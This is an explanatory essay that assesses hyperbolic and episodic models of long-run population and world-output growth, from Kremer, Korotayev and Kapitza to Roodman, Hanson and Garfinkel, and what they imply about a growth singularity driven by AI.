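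Backtests are harder to pass because each curve is fitted without the data it has to forecast. The forecaster fits the curves to data up to some past date, forecasts the rest, and repeats this with later cut-offs. The hyperbola should forecast the held-out data better than the exponential does. Roodman ran a similar test on world output, and his model, fitted to data up to 1700, somewhat underpredicted output in 1820.

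Researchers sometimes defend a model after it fails a backtest. The economist James Feigenbaum found that the oscillations in one stock market series were no longer statistically significant once he left out the last year of data. Sornette and Johansen replied that estimates far from t_c are bound to be poor and that a single failure is not enough to reject the model. This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it mostly concedes the practical objection, because a model that nobody can identify until the final year gives little warning.

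### Whether the date stays put

Repeating the fit as new data arrive also shows whether t_c moves. On a reciprocal plot, a line through the latest points reaches zero after a time equal to 1 divided by the current growth rate. For a true hyperbola with q = 1, that date never changes. For an exponential growing at 2 per cent a year, it is always 50 years away, so it recedes by one year every year. For linear growth, it recedes by two years every year.

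A slowly receding date is harder to interpret. Hao and colleagues show that if the true power q differs from the assumed one, the estimated date drifts in a straight line towards the true date. If q is really 2 and the forecaster assumes 1, the estimate is too early and recedes by half a year every year. They correct the forecast by finding where the line of estimates will meet the present date. In their tests on rock samples and a volcano, this gave a time very close to the actual failure. Drift alone therefore does not refute a singularity, but exponential growth would produce a date that recedes by a year every year.

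Johansen and Sornette's population fits come close to that. They used a hyperbola with oscillations and a free exponent, and refitted it with different end dates:

| Last year of data | Fitted t_c | Years left |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 2034 | 64 |
| 1980 | 2043 | 63 |
| 1990 | 2043 | 53 |
| 1998 | 2056 | 58 |
| 1999 | 2062 | 62 |

Adding about 30 years of new data moved the fitted singularity date 28 years later. Leaving out the earliest centuries instead moved it only between 2053 and 2059. Johansen and Sornette set aside the 1970 result as a discrepancy and called the remaining window, 2052 plus or minus 10 years, "rather well-constrained". The shift toward later dates as data were added suggests otherwise, because a range computed from the scatter of past fits doesn't account for that trend.

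### A singularity on a Tuesday

*The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (Pedersen, 2026) applies several of these methods to AI, half as a joke, and arrives at a Tuesday in 2034, with a countdown to the millisecond. It uses five series: scores on MMLU (a multiple-choice test for language models), tokens (pieces of text) per dollar, the time between major model releases, the share of code written by the assistant Copilot, and the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI. Pedersen fits each series with k/(t_c - t) + c, where k and c differ between series.

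Minimising the total error over all five series gave no date, because the best t_c was always the latest one the search allowed. With a very distant t_c, this formula becomes a straight line, and straight lines fitted most of the series well. Pedersen then looked for series in which R-squared peaked at a finite date and found only one, the paper count. Without it, the best date was again the latest one allowed, while removing any other series changed nothing. When a reader found three wrong MMLU scores, Pedersen corrected them and got the same date to the millisecond.

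Pedersen made a good check by leaving out one series at a time, and openly reports that the date describes researchers' excitement rather than what machines can do. But even for the paper count, the peak in R-squared shows only that the series curves upward. Fitting Pedersen's formula to the exponential in the four-point example also produces a peak, with an R-squared above 0.999 at a t_c of about year 165, compared with 0.98 for a straight line. The essay never fits an exponential to the paper count, so it gives no reason to prefer a singularity to ordinary exponential growth. Its 95 per cent interval doesn't help to choose between them because it assumes the hyperbola.

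Pedersen's other conclusion, that machines are improving at a constant rate, does not follow either. The essay takes the logarithm of tokens per dollar before fitting, so a straight line means exponential growth. MMLU scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, so they cannot have a singularity, whatever happens to the underlying ability. The Copilot series has only two points, which any curve with two free parameters fits perfectly.

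## Why more people and more ideas could speed each other up

Curves with and without a singularity can fit the same data almost equally well, so a causal reason to expect one of them is useful. Von Foerster and his co-authors offered only a loose argument about coalitions. Economists argue more specifically that people invent things, the inventions let the land feed more people, and the extra people invent still more.

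This argument works only if more people have more ideas, everybody can use the same idea at the same time, and better technology leads to a larger population rather than a richer one.

Economists call ideas nonrival because many people can use the same idea at once. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* illustrates this with a car factory. A company that builds an identical second factory needs twice the workers and machines, but it can reuse the car designs and the idea of an assembly line. An invention therefore costs the same to develop however many people use it.

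The premise about population comes from Thomas Malthus. When income rises above subsistence, population grows until each person has so little land that income falls back to that level.

### Deriving the hyperbola

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, turns the three premises into equations. He assumes that the amount of land is fixed and that output is A N^(1-s), where A is the level of technology, N is population and s is land's share of output. He takes s to be about a third in a farming economy, since landlords usually received less than half of a sharecropper's harvest.

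Income per person is then A N^(-s), which falls as the population grows. If income always returns to subsistence, A and N^s must rise in proportion, which gives

growth rate of N = (1/s) × growth rate of A

With s at one third, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people. Kremer next assumes that each person is equally likely to invent something whatever the size of the population, and that each invention improves technology by a constant percentage. So

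growth rate of A = g N

where g is the research productivity of an average person. Putting the two together gives

dN/dt = (g/s) N²

This is hyperbolic growth with a growth exponent p of 2, almost exactly the value von Foerster had found by fitting population data. A population of 100 million has ten times the percentage growth rate of a population of 10 million, so it adds a hundred times as many people each year.

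An older rival explanation, from the economist Ester Boserup, is that crowding forces people to adopt new techniques. Kremer objects that incomes and the pace of invention rose together over most of history. If need drove invention, it should have slowed as people grew richer.

### A million years of population growth

Kremer compared population with its growth rate over 37 periods between one million BCE and 1990. Each extra billion people was associated with a growth rate about 0.52 percentage points higher, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through the origin, as the model requires. If population had followed that line from its 1960 level, it would reach a singularity in about 2023. When Kremer let the exponent p vary, his estimates ranged from 1.9 to 2.4, depending on how he weighted the periods and whether he ended the data in 1960. He cautioned that the data do not distinguish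 well between these values.

The acceleration in population growth is hard to doubt. Kremer's figures show population growing by less than 0.001% a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BCE, 0.037% a year over the next ten thousand years, and 0.073% a year from year 1 to 1600.

If g and s are constant, the growth rate should be strictly proportional to population, so the rate per billion people should be the same in every era. But fitting the equation to the start and end of three periods in Kremer's table gives 2.4% per billion from 10,000 BCE to year 1, 0.25% from year 1 to 1650 and 0.49% from 1650 to 1960, a tenfold range. This variation barely affects the regression, because errors are measured in absolute terms and ancient growth rates were tiny. Kremer noticed a possible break around 200 BCE and suggested that the settling of new land, biological evolution or chance might explain it.

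The ancient figures are also uncertain. Most of them come from the McEvedy and Jones atlas that Guinnane criticised. Kremer argues that random errors should hide the relationship rather than create it, since an underestimate at one date makes the population look small and the growth that follows look fast. He got similar slopes from two of three other population series and a steeper one from the third. But the series differ greatly for early history. For 4000 BCE, one gives 86.5 million people and the atlas gives 7 million. If both support the model, most of that support must come from recent centuries.

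Later models are not fully independent checks either. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones, 1999) uses Kremer's population series in a growth model where living standards stay nearly flat for millennia and then climb steeply.

### Regions cut off by the sea

Kremer's other test compares isolated regions, so it doesn't need a long time series. At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BCE, rising seas flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island nearby. If the regions began with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more potential inventors and should have developed more advanced technology by the time Columbus restored contact.

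The last column below gives the densities that Kremer calculated from his model, after choosing research productivity to match the Old World.

| Region | Land (million km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

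Technology followed the same order. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang, the spear-thrower and stone tools with handles, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut it off. Kremer reckons that if population had no effect, the chance of the four regions falling into this order would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

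The numbers fit less well than the ranking. To match the Old World's density, the model needs a growth rate of 3.35% per billion people, more than six times the slope in the time series. Even at that rate, it underpredicts density in the Americas by a factor of six. Kremer attributes some of the mismatch to poor estimates for 10,000 BCE, differences in land quality, and counting sub-Saharan Africa as part of the Old World.

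This is still better evidence of cause than the regression, because geography fixed the land areas and no shared upward trend could produce the ranking. But five regions are a very small sample. Luck is unlikely to explain the ranking, at odds of 1 in 24, but population may not be the cause either. A large landmass also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which could help its inhabitants regardless of how many there were.

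### Separate equations for people and technology

In Kremer's simple model, population jumps at once to whatever level technology allows. Korotayev (2005), in *A Compact Macromodel of World System Evolution*, gave each its own equation:

dN/dt = a(K - N)N

dK/dt = cNK

Here K is the number of people the Earth can support with existing technology, a sets how quickly population approaches that limit, and c is the inventiveness of an average person. As long as the population N stays close to K, both follow roughly the same hyperbola as in Kremer's model.

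Korotayev fitted this model to world population estimates, choosing c for each period to minimise the squared errors. R-squared was 0.998 for 1650 to 1962, 0.997 for 500 BCE to 1962, and 0.964 for 10,000 to 500 BCE. The best-fitting c for the earliest period was about eight times its later value. Korotayev takes this as a sign that relations between societies changed radically in the first millennium BCE, when ironworking spread from the Atlantic to the Pacific within a few centuries. But c fell at that point, when it should have risen because better-connected societies share more inventions.

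Korotayev says the model only works for people who are in contact. If world population quadruples because four isolated groups exist instead of one, four times as many inventions appear, but each group gets only its own, so technology improves no faster in any of them. He notes, however, that by the first century CE more than 90% of people already lived in the connected belt from the Mediterranean to East Asia. Slow contact is enough, as Kremer also points out. Belgium, for example, has invented little of what it uses, but it is rich because it can adopt what others invent.

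Korotayev and Malkov (2012), in *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth*, replaced technology with something easier to measure. Their S is surplus, the income per person above a subsistence level of $440 a year in 1990 prices:

dN/dt = aSN

dS/dt = cNS

In this model, population and surplus both grow in inverse proportion to the time left before t_c. Total output is roughly their product once surplus is large, so it grows with the inverse square of that time. Korotayev and Malkov fitted the model to the economist Angus Maddison's estimates for the years 1 to 1973, and got an R-squared of 0.992 for population and 0.999 for output. A plain hyperbola with no underlying model gets 0.996 for output, so the high scores are weak evidence for the mechanism. *Mathematical model of world population, economics, technology and education growth* (Korotayev, Malkov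 and Khaltourina, 2005) added a third equation for education.

The physicist Sergei Kapitza took a different route in the 1990s. He treated humanity as a single system, much as physicists treat a gas, and made no attempt to separate farming, births and invention. For recent centuries his equation is

dN/dt = C/((t_c - t)² + τ²)

Without τ, the equation is von Foerster's hyperbola, and C sets its scale. Kapitza added τ because he thought growth could not keep speeding up once the time it took became comparable to a human lifespan. His best fit gave τ = 42 years and t_c = 2007, which in this equation is the year of the largest annual increase, not a singularity. Population then levels off at about 14 billion, and Kapitza held that this would happen for internal reasons, without any shortage of resources.

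Kapitza built the slowdown into his equation, and the data that determine τ come mostly from that slowdown, which had begun before he wrote. His model puts the peak growth rate at 1.7% in 1989, which is at least two decades too late and somewhat too low. For 2025 it gives 8.75 billion people, about half a billion too many.

### How rising income stopped raising population

The Malthusian premise holds up fairly well for the centuries before industrialization. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, compared countries between the years 1 and 1500 and found that better technology and more productive land went with denser populations but not with noticeably higher incomes.

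The link between income and population growth later reversed. Korotayev and Malkov find that from year 1 to 1973 world population grew faster as surplus rose, with a correlation of 0.96. Between about $440 and $3,500 of income per person, better food, sanitation and medicine cut death rates, while birth rates stayed high or rose. As world income passed roughly $3,000, the correlation fell to zero, and at higher incomes it became strongly negative. They report -0.995 for the richest range, but its size means little because it is based on nine consecutive years in which one series rose and the other fell. Comparisons between countries show the same reversal. At higher incomes, death rates could fall little further, and birth rates dropped as education, social security and family planning spread.

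The full version of Kremer's model includes this reversal. Population takes time to respond, so as technology speeds up, population growth lags behind it and income slowly rises. Once income is high enough, people start having fewer children and population growth slows. Kremer published the model after the slowdown was visible, so it doesn't count as a successful forecast. But it explains why the 1960 population forecast failed without any famine, and the same mechanism that produces the acceleration also removes the singularity.

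### Do more people really produce more ideas?

Ancient Greece, Song China, Renaissance Italy and industrial England produced far more than their share of inventions, while many populous regions produced few. Kremer accepts that institutions and income affect research productivity, and that they may matter more than population over a century or between countries. For his model, he only has to assume that differences in productivity average out over very long periods and do not depend on population.

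He also considers whether extra people might slow invention by making everyone poorer. With land's share at one third, they would slow it only if a person's chance of inventing something rose faster than the cube of income.

His assumption that every invention improves technology by a constant percentage is much more vulnerable. In the 1990s the economist Charles Jones proposed a more general equation:

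dA/dt = d L^m A^(1-b)

L is the number of people doing research, which in Kremer's setting is the whole population, and d is a constant. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of technology, d L^m A^(-b).

The parameter m measures how progress depends on the number of researchers. If m is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If m is below 1, they make less than twice as much because some of them duplicate each other's work. If m is above 1, they make more than twice as much because they make each other more productive.

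The parameter b measures how much harder progress becomes as technology improves. When b is 0, the same effort always yields the same percentage gain, as in Kremer's simple model. When b is 1, the same effort yields the same absolute gain, which is a smaller percentage as technology improves. When b is negative, each discovery makes the next one easier to find.

### Which values allow acceleration

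If the number of researchers, L, is constant, technology follows dA/dt = constant × A^(1-b), so its growth exponent is 1 - b, whatever the value of m. Growth accelerates only if b is negative. If b is positive, technology keeps improving, but by a smaller and smaller percentage.

If population follows technology, more of it means more researchers. Since A rises in proportion to N^s, the growth rate of population is proportional to N^(m - bs), and the growth exponent of population is

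p = 1 + m - bs

Growth is hyperbolic whenever m is greater than bs. If land's share s is one third, this requires b to be less than 3m. Growth can therefore speed up even as ideas become much harder to find, because each 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people to look for the next one. For example, if m and b both equal 1, p is 5/3.

The table sets s at one third and assumes that m is positive.

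| b | Constant population | Population growing at a steady rate n | Population that follows technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Hyperbolic | Reaches infinity even sooner | Hyperbolic |
| 0 | Exponential | Superexponential, but finite at every date | Hyperbolic |
| Between 0 and 3m | Growth rate falls | Growth rate settles at mn/b | Hyperbolic |
| Exactly 3m | Growth rate falls | Growth rate settles at mn/b | Exponential |
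| Above 3m | Growth rate falls | Growth rate settles at mn/b | Growth rate falls |

Population history alone isn't enough to estimate m and b separately. If m were 0 and b were -3, technology would speed itself up without any help from extra people, and p would still be 2. Kremer rules this out with modern data. Technology doubled after the Second World War, which with b at -3 would have made it grow eight times as fast, but no such acceleration occurred. He rejects every negative b on similar grounds. Growth in income per person rose from 0.5% to 2% a year during the nineteenth century, and with a negative b it should have risen even more in the twentieth, but it didn't.

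Kremer estimated both parameters by combining a p of 2 for the distant past with modern growth rates of 2% a year for technology and 1% for population. This gives m = 6/5 and b = 3/5, well within the range that allows acceleration.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The best-known evidence that b is positive comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues' *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017). They define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers. They calculate that number by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers. If b were 0 and m were 1, research productivity would stay constant.

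Research productivity, meaning growth per unit of research effort, fell in almost every area studied. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, research effort in the United States rose by a factor of 23, while overall productivity growth fell by a bit less than half. Research productivity therefore dropped by a factor of 41, or about 5% a year. Doubling computer chip density every two years came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity also fell by about 5% a year for crop yields and at a similar rate for treatments of cancer and heart disease. Across firms it fell by about 10% a year on average, though results varied widely and the firm data are weaker.

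If m is 1, b is roughly the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the rate at which the technology improves. For computer chips, that is 6.8% divided by 35%, or about 0.2. b can be this small despite a huge increase in researchers because chips improved so fast. For the whole economy, where productivity grew by perhaps 1.5% to 2% a year, the same calculation gives a b of around 3. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods for estimating the two parameters, also treats this evidence as consistent with positive values of both.

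A b of 3 would fall on the table's boundary, where growth is only exponential even if population follows technology. Kremer's estimate is five times smaller, mainly because he counts everybody as a potential inventor, and population has grown far more slowly than research spending. His method seems to suit a world without laboratories better. Including capital, such as tools and buildings, in the model also moves the boundary. Kremer suggests that land's share might then be only a tenth, and with that share, a b of 3 and an m of 1 still give a p of 1.7. The modern evidence therefore doesn't refute the population feedback of the past, though it makes acceleration with a constant number of researchers look very unlikely.

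The main recent challenge is *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), which followed patenting by US firms over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research input had risen. Patents were still associated with faster growth in a firm's productivity, but the growth that remained after accounting for patents had declined. Asterisk, describing an earlier version, reports that the average firm's ratio of patents to research spending had risen by 50% since 1977, although the figures vary too much to be sure that it rose at all. The number of breakthrough patents per dollar had tripled, counting as breakthroughs those whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones.

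Asterisk concludes that the problem is in markets, where innovative firms no longer gain ground on less productive rivals as they once did. That may be right, but patent counts are an imperfect measure of ideas because they also depend on patent law and on how keen firms are to file. Bloom and colleagues had already conceded much of the point, writing that a more accurate title for their paper might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

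The dispute matters for models of acceleration mainly because of its implications for future growth. The feedback runs through productivity, so more patents can't sustain it if they no longer raise output. But if research productivity has declined because of markets, and not because technology is already advanced, then estimates of b that include the whole decline are too high, and better markets could restore some of the lost growth.

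The old loop does not return in either account, because people in rich countries no longer respond to higher income by having more children. With b above 0, steady growth requires a growing research effort. Countries have managed that partly by moving a larger share of workers into research, which cannot continue forever. In a later review of these models, Jones mentions that untapped talent in China and India and among women could keep the number of researchers rising. He also mentions that research effort could keep growing if machines replaced people in producing ideas, which could make growth speed up again.

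## World output: one smooth acceleration or a series of growth eras

World population growth peaked in the 1960s, but gross world product, the total value of what people produce, kept growing quickly for longer and doubled between 2000 and 2019. If invention depends on the resources a society can spend on it, gross world product may track the feedback between size and growth better than population does. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) fits one continuous acceleration to the history of gross world product. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) divides much the same history into long eras of steady growth with jumps between them.

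### Adding chance to the hyperbola

Most earlier researchers fitted a finished curve and treated each gap between the curve and the data as an error with no consequences. But a plague that halves output also leaves fewer people and less wealth to produce the next inventions. Roodman therefore puts the shocks inside the growth equation:

dY = (k Y^p + δY) dt + σ √(Y × Y^p) dW

Y is gross world product. The first term gives hyperbolic growth when p is above 1, and the second is a steady gain or loss, such as buildings wearing out. In the last term, dW is a new random draw at every instant, and σ sets the typical size of the shocks. Each shock changes Y, which sets the growth rate, so one bad century can delay all later growth. In simulated histories, people may invent the wheel a thousand years early or not at all.

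Roodman chose the form of the random term for convenience, because it makes Y^(-(p-1)) follow an equation from finance whose probabilities have an exact formula. Output becomes infinite when Y^(-(p-1)) reaches zero. But p controls both the growth and the size of the shocks, so the model may misstate how random history has been.

His data run from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Population comes mostly from the McEvedy and Jones atlas, and income from Angus Maddison's estimates, which begin in year 1. For 10,000 BCE he multiplies 4 million people by a subsistence income of $400 a year, which gives $1.6 billion in 1990 prices. By 2019 the total is $73.6 trillion. For the years between Maddison's early estimates, he assumes income per person rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows income per person dropping slightly after the Black Death, from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, although historians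 think European survivors grew richer. Until about 1800, the output series is largely the population series multiplied by a nearly constant income, so it adds little independent evidence about ancient growth.

### The fitted dates

Roodman's preferred estimate of p is 1.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Starting from output in 2019, the median singularity date is 2047, and the probability that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69.

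He gives a 95% range for the median date of 16 years either side of 2047, assuming that the equation is correct. Dates in individual simulated histories vary far more when the simulation starts early. In simulations starting in 10,000 BCE, the median date is 1527, but one history reaches infinity before 3000 BCE and others have not done so by 5000 CE. By 2019, output is so large that the equation leaves little time for further shocks to matter.

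Other choices of data give other medians:

| Data | Exponent p | Median singularity date |
|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 1.55 | 2047 |
| The same, with ancient output cut by up to 63% | 1.49 | 2050 |
| The same, with ancient output raised up to 2.7 times | 1.62 | 2043 |
| From 1 million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 1.63 | 2041 |
| From 1 million BCE, annual figures after 1950 | 1.52 | 2060 |
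| Preferred series, ending in 2000 | 1.60 | 2031 |
| Brad DeLong's output series, ending in 2000 | 1.52 | 2022 |

Large errors in the ancient figures hardly change the predicted date. The year in which the data end matters much more. When the preferred series stops in 2000, the median is 2031. Adding 19 years of data delays it by 16 years, to 2047, which is close to the one year of delay per added year of data that exponential growth would produce.

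Fitted to population, the same equation gives a median date of 2175. It fits income per person badly. Fitted to the full million years, it gives early humans a 97.8% chance of never taking off, and only one of 99 simulated histories took off. Roodman suggests that either humanity was very lucky or the model leaves out something important, and he thinks it surely leaves things out. One omission is the Malthusian balance between population and income.

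### Predicting each period from the ones before

Actual output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the histories simulated from 10,000 BCE. The match is close, but Roodman had fitted the equation to all of the same data. In a harder test, he took 14 dates from 1600 to 2019, fitted the equation only to the data before each one, and compared actual output with simulated continuations. If the equation were right, the 14 results should scatter evenly, with no pattern from one date to the next.

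World output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of what Roodman's model predicted from earlier data. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though by then the model had been fitted to data that included the early Industrial Revolution. All four observations since 1990 are at low percentiles. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the earlier record implied.

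A smooth hyperbola with p at 1.55 and a singularity date of 2047 rises much faster than world output has in recent decades. It grows by about 6.5% a year in 2019, whereas output had grown by an average of 3.7% a year since 2000. From 2019 to 2026 the curve rises by nearly 70%, while actual output rose by roughly a fifth, according to International Monetary Fund figures. The curve therefore fits poorly in the period with the most reliable data, although a few slow decades cannot rule out a later acceleration, since earlier slowdowns also ended.

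### Hanson's three eras

Hanson starts from DeLong's output series and replaces its oldest population figures with estimates partly based on genetics, which reach back to 2 million BCE. He models output as the sum of several exponentials, each with its own doubling time. The slowest dominates at first, until a faster one that started out tiny overtakes it.

A simple sum of four exponentials fits the 54 data points with an average error of 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which becomes infinite in 2004. The exponentials have more free parameters, but that alone doesn't explain such a large difference. It would be fairer to compare them with a hyperbola with random shocks, like Roodman's, which can deviate from the smooth curve for centuries.

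One of the four terms, with a doubling time of 58 years, matches no recognisable era. Hanson therefore prefers to combine two growing quantities x and y as (x^a + y^a)^(1/a), where a sets the speed of the transition. If a is 1, this is the ordinary sum. A large a makes the switch sudden, and an a near 0 makes it very slow. With this formula he needs only three eras:

| Era | Doubling time | Start of dominance | Doublings of output |
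|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | More than 9.2 |

The value of a is 2.4 for the switch to farming and 0.094 for the switch to industry. Hanson attributes the difference to farmers and foragers competing for the same land and labour, while industry and farming helped each other. Because the switch to industry was slow, the world economy was doubling about every 15 years when he wrote, not every 6.3.

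The slow growth of recent decades is a problem for this model too. The model implies that the farming and industry eras contributed equally in 2020, so the growth rate should have been the average of their separate rates, or about 5.5% a year, which is well above the actual rate.

### From three eras to a fourth

Output doubled about 250 times as fast under farming as under foraging, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. Hanson also compares foraging with the period before humans, when the largest animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years. Foraging output doubled about 150 times as fast. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these ratios gives a next era in which the economy doubles every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

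To estimate when the next era will begin, he assumes that each era lasts for a similar number of doublings. If he counts how much each era added to world output, the next era should already have begun, in 1976 or 1996. If he counts how many times each era's own term doubled while it dominated, the dates are 2067 and 2075. The comparison with brain growth gives 2072 or 2120, depending on which count he uses.

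Three eras contain only two transitions, which is far too few to show how much such jumps vary. The third ratio compares brain size with economic output, which are different quantities. Even the narrow range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks depends on the formula. With the sum of four exponentials, the same reasoning gives a next doubling time of 18 days to four years, mainly because the 58-year term then counts as a separate era. Hanson assumes another transition in order to date it, so none of these calculations can show that one will happen.

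He did run a backtest, fitting his models to data up to 1900. The sum of four exponentials forecast that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and output actually grew 37-fold. His preferred formula forecast only 22-fold growth because it dated the arrival of industry to 2060 instead of 2020, though it gave almost the same doubling time for industry. The simple sum's forecast is impressive, but he chose the number of terms already knowing how output grew in the twentieth century.

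In *Testing My Growth Model*, a later post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson forecasts that within about a century the economy will shift, in less than five years, to doubling every month or faster. He also proposes testing the model against the past, since it implies that foraging gave way to farming about as smoothly as farming gave way to industry. In support he cites stone-tipped spears made 200,000 years earlier than archaeologists had thought, and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with artefacts typical of much later villages. These finds suggest a gradual change, but in his own fit the switch to farming was much sharper than the switch to industry.

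### Garfinkel's single take-off

The growth rate may have changed only once. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel tests the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century, and finds very little support for it. Growth clearly sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he sees almost no evidence that this continued an older trend.

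Garfinkel argues mainly from the poor quality of the data, and the ancient acceleration is sensitive to errors in it. The McEvedy and Jones atlas gives a world population of 4 million in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in year 1 and 425 million in 1500. On these figures, growth rises from about 0.04% a year before year 1 to 0.06% a year after it. If the true population in year 1 was 50% higher, the rates become 0.04% and 0.03%, and the acceleration disappears. Garfinkel also thinks that Kremer's model exaggerates the role of invention in early growth. When he estimated one of the model's parameters from more recent data, it no longer necessarily produced hyperbolic growth.

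Paul Christiano, replying to Garfinkel, accepts that the figures for years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, but argues that dropping them also removes some of the best evidence against steady acceleration, since they show slower growth than the hyperbola implies. The remaining data show a clear overall speed-up and a well-documented acceleration after 1500, which a series of exponentials fits badly. Christiano also prefers the hyperbola because it needs fewer parameters, and argues that random shocks can make continuous growth look as if it came in separate eras.

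Roodman replies, in the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, that Garfinkel mostly tests the wrong exponent. Kremer's exponent, p = 2, makes the growth rate proportional to size, but any p above 1 leads to a singularity, and Roodman's own estimate is 1.55. Evidence against Kremer's exponent is therefore not evidence against acceleration. Roodman still finds it quite plausible that growth speeds up in episodes, and his favourite part of Garfinkel's essay is the radiocarbon research suggesting that farming brought separate accelerations in different regions. He would like to see a simple set of equations that produces such episodes.

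Garfinkel has the better case on the ancient record. A trend is weak evidence for any model if an ordinary error in one population figure can erase it. Christiano's argument from simplicity is reasonable, but it is mostly a guide to what to believe when the data are inconclusive. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* reaches a similar position, calling the past a reasonable but ambiguous fit to acceleration.

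Some writers go further and place the singularity in the past. *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"* (DeLong, 2013) identifies it with the long nineteenth century and doubts that people will ever again see such profound change happen so quickly. *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (Naudé, 2026) dates the start of the take-off to 1700 by finding the level above which yearly outputs follow a power law. This method cannot distinguish a single take-off from a long acceleration, because yearly outputs along a smooth hyperbola also follow a power law, with fewer years at each higher level. The year 1700 is also one of the few early dates for which Maddison made an estimate.

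Productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, shows a different kind of era. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, finds that productivity rises by a roughly constant amount each year, not a constant percentage, and that this amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, report strong evidence for this pattern across countries and periods. If each year adds an amount equal to 1.5% of today's productivity, the growth rate will have fallen to 0.75% by the time productivity doubles. Additive growth would therefore explain the recent slowdown better than Roodman's model or Hanson's, though it doesn't explain why the yearly amount increased at those three dates.

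### What each reading forecasts

| Reading | Forecast for this century |
|---|---|
| Continuous acceleration (Roodman) | Median singularity date of 2047 |
| Growth eras (Hanson) | Steady growth, then a sudden shift to doubling every week or two, perhaps between 2067 and 2120 |
| A single take-off (Garfinkel) | No historical trend towards another acceleration |
| Constant additions to productivity (Philippon) | A slowly falling rate of productivity growth, unless the additions jump again |

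*Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* restates the first forecast as a 50% chance that world output will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043, which is easier to check. The conventional forecast, which Roodman set out to challenge, is that output will grow by 2.5% a year or less as population levels off and poorer countries finish catching up.

Continuous and episodic growth could lead to similar long-run outcomes. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* points out that with separate eras, growth should stay slower for now but might later jump to a much faster rate. Roodman adds that Hanson's pattern could also lead to a singularity. If an era with a doubling time of weeks gave way to a still faster one after a few doublings, later eras would soon last days, then seconds.

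Roodman does not take the infinity literally. When he adds natural resources that economic activity uses up, the simulated economy takes off and then collapses as they run out. He reads his result as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could swing sharply in either direction. He considers AI the most plausible cause of a sharp rise. Hanson agrees about the cause, in a passage that *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, and thinks yet another transition might follow within a year or two.

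### Machines in place of children

The old feedback loop broke when people stopped having more children as they got richer, but people can still invest output in machines. If machines could do the work that people do, including research, they could replace a growing population in the loop.

Roodman illustrates the loop with an imaginary economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, reinvestment doubles all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills would double output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output quadruples to 4. The next generation can invest four times as much, so each input rises by 4 units, from 2 to 6, and output grows ninefold, to 36. In standard growth models, economists avoid this explosion by assuming that labour and technology grow at fixed rates, regardless of output.

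*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines "explosive" growth as growth above 30% a year. Replacing workers with machines might produce such growth for a while without any new ideas. Suppose a machine costing $100,000 does work worth $60,000 a year, a tenth of the machines wear out each year, and their owners reinvest half of what they earn. The stock of machines then grows by 20% a year, or by 50% if the owners reinvest everything. This growth is fast but exponential. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) argues that fast growth depends crucially on returns on investment. People's impatience normally limits how much they invest, and only a technology that raised returns enormously would move the economy into a fast mode in which the world's wealth is the limit.

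Growth can keep speeding up only if technology also improves. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out the conditions in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). If machines do all the work of producing goods while technology improves at a constant rate set outside the model, the growth rate rises forever but output stays finite at every date. If machines also do the research, output can become infinite at a finite date, even when ideas are getting harder to find.

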